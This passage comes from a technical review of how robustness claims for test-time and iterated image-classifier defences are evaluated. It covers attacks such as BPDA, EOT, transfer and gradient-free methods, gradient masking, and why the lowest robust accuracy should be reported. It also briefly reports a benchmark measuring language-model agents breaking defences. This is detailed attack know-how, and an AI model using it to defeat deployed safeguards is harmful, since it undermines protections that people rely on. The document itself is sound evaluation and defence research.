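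Croce and colleagues made their perturbations against a five-step version instead, using BPDA and four random samples, and then scored the images on the full 20-step defence. They did this with three robust classifiers:

| Static model's accuracy | Transfer from the static model | Transfer from the 5-step version | Either attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
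| 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

The last column shows a loss of 2 points on one classifier and essentially no change on the others. An evaluator who stopped at the second column would have credited the defence with gains of 3 to 9 points. As with repeated JPEG, an attack on a shortened version of the procedure also worked well on the full one.

SOAP looks for a small change to the image that makes the classifier give similar answers to two altered copies of it. It runs five steps for each of eleven possible sizes of change and keeps the best result. Here Croce and colleagues used the intermediate images. If the defence passes through images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, their attack moves along

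$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u=x_j}$$

Plain BPDA with the identity would use only the last term of the average. Averaging pushes every intermediate image towards a wrong answer, so the attack depends less on where the purification stops. After 1,000 attack steps, accuracy was 3.7%, down from a reported 51.02%. Croce and colleagues don't give a figure for plain BPDA with the same number of steps, so how much of the drop came from averaging is unknown.

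The 51.02% figure should have looked suspicious. It came from a transferred single-step attack, which was often stronger than multi-step PGD in the original evaluation. PGD repeats the same kind of step, so it shouldn't do worse unless something is wrong with the PGD attack.

### A defence that cannot change the answer

The anti-adversary defence can be analysed without running any attack. It takes the classifier's own prediction $\hat y$ and moves the image for two steps to make the classifier more confident in it:

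$$\hat y = \arg\max_k f_k(x), \qquad x' \approx \arg\min_{u}\, L\big(f(u), \hat y\big)$$

Moving an image to raise the score of the winning class leaves that class winning, so

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') = \hat y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

The defended and undefended classifiers therefore give the same label to every image, so they have the same adversarial images and the same true robust accuracy. Any measured gain must come from gradient masking, which occurs because the inflated confidence flattens the loss.

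The designers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues ran the label-only RayS attack with 10,000 queries per image and got 66.6% both with and without the defence. Images made with APGD on the static model lowered both versions to 63.7%. The defence's entry in the results table should arguably be 63.7%, the lower figure. The RayS result also shows that an attacker can get round this defence without any knowledge of the static model.

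The designers had also run label-only attacks and reported 86.0% accuracy for the classifier both with and without the defence. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so those attacks had barely worked even on the undefended classifier.

The argument assumes small steps, because a large one can overshoot and change the label. Croce and colleagues saw this occasionally, and it disappeared with a smaller step size. Overshooting was more common when *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) adapted the defence to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. At 1/255, on images made by an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy averaged over 16 datasets was 12.01% with the defence and 2.70% without it. At 4/255, accuracy with the defence was 0.53%.

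### What a re-test can establish

If an attack within the agreed budget reduces SOAP's accuracy to 3.7%, the claimed robustness of 51.02% is false for that model, and no later experiment can change that. The 3.7% is only an upper bound on SOAP's robustness, since a better attack could lower it further, as happened with SODEF.

Small differences from the static model are less certain than the large drops. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on a robust accuracy near 50% is about 3 points either way. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but the contrastive purifier's 1-point loss could still be chance. AID-Purifier's loss of more than 5 points on both CIFAR datasets is much less likely to be chance.

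Croce and colleagues chose the nine defences to cover the main designs, not at random. They list 14 others that they left out, mostly because earlier work had already analysed them or because they appeared too late. All nine failed, which is a good reason to distrust a new claim of this kind but doesn't prove that computing at test time can never help. Croce and colleagues still regard it as a promising direction.

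Re-testing takes a lot of skilled work, because a different attack worked best in almost every case. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether language-model agents could do this work. In March 2025, their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the defences in research code. Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what agents can do today.

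*Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) cites the re-tests, but its comparison tables still list the refuted figures of 79.21% for the anti-adversary defence and 70.01% for a version of ADP.

### Newer defences and the attacks their designers ran

More designers now report both a test that ignores the test-time procedure and one that accounts for it. The table compares the two results for four defences. Datasets and budgets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

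| Defence | Test | Attack ignores the defence | Attack targets the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | CLIP, six datasets, 4/255 | 16.46 | 1.28 |
| ATAC | CLIP, six datasets, 4/255 | 76.67 | 7.21 |
| Backdoor as Probe | CLIP, ImageNet, 1/255 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| Robust Feature Inference | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.02 | 43.29 |

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced TTC, which runs a few steps of PGD on the incoming image to push its features away from where they started, on the theory that an attacked image sits in a small misleading region. The paper's main results assume that the attacker doesn't know about this step. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) attacked TTC directly and found that it had almost no robustness left.

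Their own defence, ATAC, compares an image's features with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the features all shift in a consistent direction, it treats the image as attacked and corrects the features along that direction. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.94% on attacked images and 60.20% on clean ones. A competent attack can't raise accuracy above the clean level, because it is always allowed to leave the image unchanged. PGD must therefore have missed a successful attack on at least a fifth of the images, and sometimes that attack was to change nothing.

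Su and Balogh traced the anomaly to the attack's use of the true label. PGD pushes the features directly away from the correct class, so the defence can compute the direction that reverses the push. A targeted attack left accuracy at 35.44% on a similar set of six datasets. The most damaging attack made ATAC more likely to apply its correction and maximised the loss of the whole pipeline, averaged over random draws. Su and Balogh count the attack's extra running time as an advantage of the defence, but the attack took only 0.65 seconds per image.

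Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, edit one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong signal, then repair the flagged images in three gradient steps. Their adaptive attack maximises the classification loss while keeping the signal below the alarm threshold. It lowers accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2% but doesn't differentiate through the repair. Without the defence, the corresponding attack leaves only 0.3% accuracy, so the repair probably accounts for nearly all of the remaining 27.2%. The result also depends on the weight given to avoiding the alarm. They tried three non-zero weights, and accuracy was 34.7% with the largest.

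Robust Feature Inference removes the less robust directions from a classifier's last layer once, before deployment, so it isn't an iterated model and adds no inference time. The direct attack was stronger than the transfer attack, as expected, and the gain over the static model was about one point. The study also shows that the static baseline needs to be tested with more than one attack. One static classifier kept about 40% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, but only 3.92% on images made against its modified version. This is evidence that PGD had failed on the static model, which makes the baseline for that comparison far too high. Singh and colleagues take it as evidence that their method doesn't mask gradients, but it supports that conclusion less strongly. Their AutoAttack results on public robust models are more reliable and show a gain of 1.2 points on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

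The purifier from Yeh and colleagues combines diffusion with a network that pushes images away from the decision boundary, and runs two denoising paths. Its accuracy was 93.75% under DiffAttack, 81.25% under BPDA with EOT, and 53.12% under PGD with EOT. DiffAttack is the weakest of the three attacks because it follows only one of the two paths. The PGD attack took more than six hours per image, and Yeh and colleagues present this running time as part of the protection. They also concede that approximate gradients may have inflated their results, which is a reasonable concern because exact gradients lowered the accuracy of similar purifiers.

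Some recent work still omits the direct attack. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, which combines predictions from several random alterations of each image while the model adapts to incoming data. The main tests reuse images perturbed using a separate model, and none of their attacks differentiates through the adapting model. An additional test averages gradients over SAFER's random alterations, but the paper claims robustness only to transferred images and leaves a fully adaptive attack as an open problem.

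## Why the lowest accuracy is the figure to report

A designer who runs several attacks on one model gets several robust accuracies. The headline figure should be the lowest, which comes from the strongest attack. "Best" and "worst" are ambiguous here because they can describe either the attack or the model. Croce and Hein, who study attacks, call a lower robust accuracy "better", while a designer would call it worse. Some papers give the attack's success rate instead of the model's accuracy, in which case the highest number is the one to report.

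### The upper-bound argument

An attack tries only some of the perturbations within the budget and may miss one that works, so it can make a deterministic model look too robust but never too fragile. With $R^*$ for the true robust accuracy on the test images and $R_a$ for the accuracy under attack $a$,

$$R^* \le R_a \;\text{ for every } a \quad\Rightarrow\quad R^* \le \min_a R_a$$

The lowest accuracy is the closest available figure to the model's true accuracy under attack, even if a crude attack produced it. A perturbation that fools the model still counts if the attack found it by luck.

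Averaging accuracy over attacks gives a worse summary than the lowest accuracy, because adding a weak attack raises the average. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 35.82% under Square, but 0% under both FAB and the margin-based version of APGD. These four results average 31.3%, although the defence's true robust accuracy is 0%.

The lowest accuracy measured under attack does not show how far below it the true accuracy under attack lies. Only a proof can supply a lower limit. For one handwritten-digit network in Croce and Hein's study, AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 93.96% and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. The evaluations of CNN-F and of the adversarially trained equilibrium models include no such proof, so their lowest figures could be slightly too high or far too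 high.

A team that tries 144 attacks will usually report a lower minimum accuracy than a team that tries two, even if their models are equally robust. The first team's figure is closer to its model's true robustness, but comparing the two figures doesn't show which model is more robust. Carlini and colleagues warn against the related mistake of drawing a conclusion about two defences when one is more robust against attack X and the other is more robust against attack Y. A fair ranking requires an equally serious effort against each model. This may well mean using different attacks, since the attack that works best on an ordinary network can fail badly on an iterated one.

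### The lowest average and the per-image worst case

There are two ways to take a minimum over attacks, and they can give different answers. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack:

| Attack | Images it fools | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| B | 4 to 8 | 50% |
| Whichever works | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The lowest average accuracy under a single attack is 50%. But an attacker can choose the method separately for each image, and only images 9 and 10 are still classified correctly under both, so accuracy in the per-image worst case is 20%.

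Let $c_{i,a}$ be 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ images,

$$R^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a c_{i,a} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,a}$$

The middle term is the per-image worst case and the right-hand term is the lowest average. Both are valid upper bounds, and the per-image worst case is at least as tight. Computing it requires no extra attacks, only a record of which images each attack succeeded on.

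Croce and Hein print the separate attacks beside the per-image figure, which shows how much the choice matters. These are three of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin-based | FAB | Square | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
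| Network that keeps the $k$ largest activations | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

In the first row the two rules differ by 0.01 points, and Carlini and colleagues also say that the strongest single attack usually comes very close to the per-image figure. The differences of about 2 points in the other rows come from models on which some attacks fail badly. Attacks often fail this way on iterated models, so the per-image rule probably matters more for them than for ordinary networks.

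When a paper gives only averages, a reader can still work out a range. Let $C$ be the clean accuracy, and assume that images the model gets wrong without an attack count as wrong afterwards. The per-image accuracy $R_{ab}$ under attacks $a$ and $b$ together then satisfies

$$\max(0,\; R_a + R_b - C) \;\le\; R_{ab} \;\le\; \min(R_a, R_b)$$

For CNN-F with averaged logits, clean accuracy is 80.27%, and the two PGD attacks reduce it to 48.72% and 55.02%. The per-image figure, which counts an image as correct only if it withstands both attacks, lies between 23.47% and 48.72%. It is probably in the upper part of that range, because both attacks tend to succeed on images close to the decision boundary. However, the two attacks target different outputs, so they may have fewer successes in common than two attacks on an ordinary network would.

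Published tables differ in how they calculate the lowest accuracy. The "Min" column that Huang and colleagues print for CNN-F gives the lowest average accuracy across attacks. Yang and colleagues also take the lowest average across their attacks on equilibrium models, but some of the entries are AutoAttack results, which are already per-image worst cases over four attacks. Croce and colleagues use the per-image worst case when they combine transfer attacks on SODEF and Hedge Defense, but several of their other re-tested figures come from a single attack.

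When a defence is random, the per-image rule can count a single unlucky run as a successful attack, as with the purifiers, and each attack added to the set makes this more likely. The measured accuracy can then be below the true accuracy, so it is no longer a reliable upper bound.

Croce and Hein reduce this effect by averaging five runs for each image and using the attack with the lower average. On one randomised defence, accuracy was 30.1% under one attack, 31.9% under another, and 26.3% when the two were combined. Part of that drop may be luck if they used the same five runs to pick the attack and to score it. Scoring the chosen adversarial image with fresh random draws would avoid this.

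### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

The main argument against reporting the lowest accuracy is that it may reflect an attacker whom a deployed system will never face. A company can keep a classifier on its own servers and return only a label. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence should be tested according to its purpose, so protecting a spam filter that attackers can't inspect calls for a different evaluation from measuring the worst case of a self-driving car's vision. Accuracy against outsiders can be measured too, and it may be much higher than accuracy against someone who has the weights. Huang and colleagues make this argument for CNN-F when they link the end-to-end column to an attacker who can't access the internal iterations.

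End-to-end PGD doesn't measure that attacker, however, because it needs the weights, and anyone who has the weights can attack the first pass too.

Keeping the weights secret is also a weak form of protection. Carlini and colleagues say a defence may rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract information about it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each image can meet both conditions. Trained weights fail the first, since replacing CNN-F's would take another 500 epochs of training. Even then, the new network might misclassify many of the same adversarial images, because such images often transfer between separately trained models.

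A designer can still publish a figure for a limited attacker, but it needs its own label, separate from the white-box result. The label should specify whether the attacker sees scores or only the predicted class, how many queries it can make, and what data or similar models it may have. Huang and colleagues give no settings for SPSA, so a reader can't tell how many queries CNN-F withstood. The number matters because Carlini and colleagues say that attacks of this kind can need more than 100,000 queries per image.

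The tests behind the label should include a score-based attack such as Square, a label-only attack such as RayS, and transfer from the closest available substitute. Huang and colleagues transferred images from an ordinary CNN. They had also trained three copies of each CNN-F model, and one of these copies would have been a closer substitute that needed no further training. They could have perturbed images against its first pass and tested them on the other two copies.

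White-box robustness implies robustness to weaker attackers, but the reverse isn't true. The lowest accuracy under white-box attack should therefore be the main figure reported for any general claim of robustness.

### Why the other columns should stay in the table

If a less informed attack does more damage than a better informed one, the better informed one has failed, usually because of gradient masking. On the network that keeps the $k$ largest activations, Square, which uses no gradients, left 20.44% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left 32.34%. FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, so it fooled the network on no additional images. The same warning sign appeared when Square left accuracy 74 points lower than PGD did on the equilibrium model that never settled, and when perturbations computed on the bare classifier did more damage to the Hyperprior defence than those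 computed by differentiating through the defence.

If a paper reports only the lowest accuracy, readers can't see this evidence or tell whether to doubt the minimum itself. When the minimum comes from a gradient-free or transfer attack, a repaired gradient attack would probably lower accuracy further. The minimum is more believable when it comes from a gradient attack that works properly and the weaker attacks leave accuracy higher, in the expected order.

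Averages can also hide the problem. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking image by image, because there should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails. They suggest checking whether those images have anything in common. The records needed to compute the per-image worst case are enough to do this.

A defence can show the warning sign and still provide real robustness. Croce and Hein found Square to be the strongest single attack on eight of nine networks for handwritten digits, and on the ninth it tied at zero accuracy. One of the eight was the well-known network by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 88.56% accuracy under Square and 90.57% under the best gradient attack. The gradient attacks could have been stronger, but as far as anyone could tell, the network's robustness was largely real.

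Odd gaps between columns can also reveal programming errors. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector of adversarial images whose designers had run PGD with two losses. At the same budget, the attack succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on more than 32% with the margin loss. The difference is usually a few points, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that the attack used the raw gradient instead of its sign. Cross-entropy gradients can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one, so without the sign step many images barely changed. The detector used the same faulty code to count the PGD steps needed to change an image's label, and Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the error fixed.

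The absence of a warning sign is much weaker evidence than its presence. SPSA never beat PGD on the same output of CNN-F, but it was weak even on the ordinary CNN, where it left 66.61% accuracy and PGD left 42.31%. Its failure to beat PGD therefore can't rule out gradient masking. A good gradient-free attack comes much closer to the strongest results. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, Square left 53.10% accuracy, about 9 points above AutoAttack's 44.04%. Evaluators should therefore run each attack on the static model first, to learn how strong the attack is where gradients work.

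The table can keep its columns without including every variant of an attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of attacks that differ in kind, each tuned to the defence, to a huge one full of near-copies. For an iterated model, each column should also list which output the attack targeted, how many rounds the gradient passed through, and how many steps and restarts the attack used.

### What the attack set should contain

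The lowest accuracy across two poor attacks means little. The experiments so far support testing iterated models with at least six kinds of attack, because each kind has uncovered a weakness that some other attack missed.

| Attack | What the evaluator does | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass | Takes the gradient from the output before any repetition | CNN-F with averaged logits |
| End-to-end | Differentiates through every round | DiffPure |
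| Partly unrolled | Differentiates through fewer rounds than the model runs | JPEG repeated fifty times |
| Intermediate-state | Targets the state after an early or middle round | The equilibrium model's early exit |
| Transfer | Perturbs images against the static model, a second copy or a shorter version | SODEF and Hedge Defense |
| Gradient-free | Searches using the complete model's scores or labels | The equilibrium model that never settled |

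For the partly unrolled and intermediate-state attacks, the evaluator has to search over the number of rounds and the starting state. The evaluator also needs BPDA for operations without a usable derivative, and Croce and colleagues advise trying several substitutes in the backward pass, including one that uses the intermediate images. For random defences, they advise either averaging gradients over many draws or fixing the seed at each attack step. They also recommend gradient-free attacks to check whether the complete defence is more robust than its static model.

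The set needs at least one attack that was not used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can adapt to its training attack, for example by masking gradients, so that testing with the same attack overstates robustness. CNN-F's lowest accuracies on CIFAR-10 come from first-pass PGD, the kind of attack that generated its adversarial training images. Another version of PGD on the same output would help less than a different kind of attack.

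Each attack also needs enough steps. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million. Doubling the number of steps is a useful check, but passing it proves little by itself. On the equilibrium model that never settled, a thousand steps with the implicit gradient lowered accuracy no more than ten did.

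The per-image rule can save computation because an image needs no further attack once one perturbation has fooled the model. If a first-pass attack needs 40 forward passes per image and an end-to-end attack needs 240, running both on 1,000 images takes 280,000 forward passes. If the model still classifies 490 images correctly after the first-pass attack, running the end-to-end attack only on those reduces the total to 157,600.

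Running the end-to-end attack on only some of the images saves time, but it leaves no accuracy figure for that attack over the full set, so readers can't tell whether it did worse than the first-pass attack. A reasonable compromise is to run every attack in full on a few hundred images and use the faster method on the rest.

### Checklists and their limits

Carlini and colleagues wrote the checklist that most later evaluations cite. It covers a precise threat model, attacks adapted to the defence, gradient-free and transfer tests, and checks that attacks have converged. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think some useless defences probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defences don't.

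A shorter list from Athalye and colleagues gives five signs of gradient masking:

- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Attacks without a budget fall short of 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues said that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise of a learned strength to a network's weights or activations. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 50.94% accuracy under ten-step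 PGD, and a version with noise in the weights had 60.60%. When each attack step averaged 25 gradients, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, more than 6 points below that of the network without noise.

Popovic and colleagues appear to have taken the clean checklist result from the defence's original paper instead of repeating all five checks on their own networks. That weakens the demonstration a little, although the drop from 60.60% to 44.50% is still strong evidence of masking. They recommend adding EOT to the list and warn that some cases may still go undetected. EOT can't help with a deterministic iterated model because every run gives the same gradient. The closest equivalent is to vary how many rounds the gradient passes through, which uncovered the masking in repeated JPEG.

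Attacks designed for a specific defence can fail as well. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, and the designers of almost all of them had already tested their defence with such an attack. One defence used a separate detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first thought its designers had done everything right. The flaw was in the attack's loss, which raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Attacking each wrong class in turn cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. They conclude that evaluators can't automate adaptive attacks, and they advise starting with the simplest attack on the whole defence and adding complexity only when it fails.

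Many researchers nevertheless use a standard suite. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as the field's way of meeting the 2019 checklist, because it has fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a variety of attacks. That is reasonable for an ordinary network, but the checklist also includes adaptive attacks, and AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimal test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excludes randomised models and models that optimise during inference, so many iterated models have no standard ranking.

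Even the lowest known accuracies on the leaderboard are not final. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built attack sets by repeatedly adding whichever attack gave the most improvement per extra step. Without tuning to the individual defences, these sets produced lower accuracies than the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading models. Automatic search can therefore improve the evaluation of ordinary networks. This doesn't contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because attacking the defences they studied often required a new loss or a change to the gradient.

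Recent guidance is no less demanding. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They consider image classifiers easier to test than language models because the perturbation budget is clear, a wrong label is easy to recognise, and gradient attacks find worst cases better than people do. For image classifiers, they say, the evaluator only has to make sure that the gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial images. Iterated models often fail that condition, so much of what makes image classifiers easy to test doesn't apply to them.

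An evaluator still has to decide when to stop attacking. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11% accuracy on the defence with one detector per class, instead of pushing towards zero, because both the defence and their attack were simple and they had no reason to expect masking. Using 200 steps with ten restarts also lowered accuracy by only about one more point. For another defence, which hides random pixels and reconstructs the image, their best attack left 15% accuracy. They couldn't get below 10% even when they attacked the classifier alone, so they judged that a better attack on the whole defence was unlikely to go much lower.
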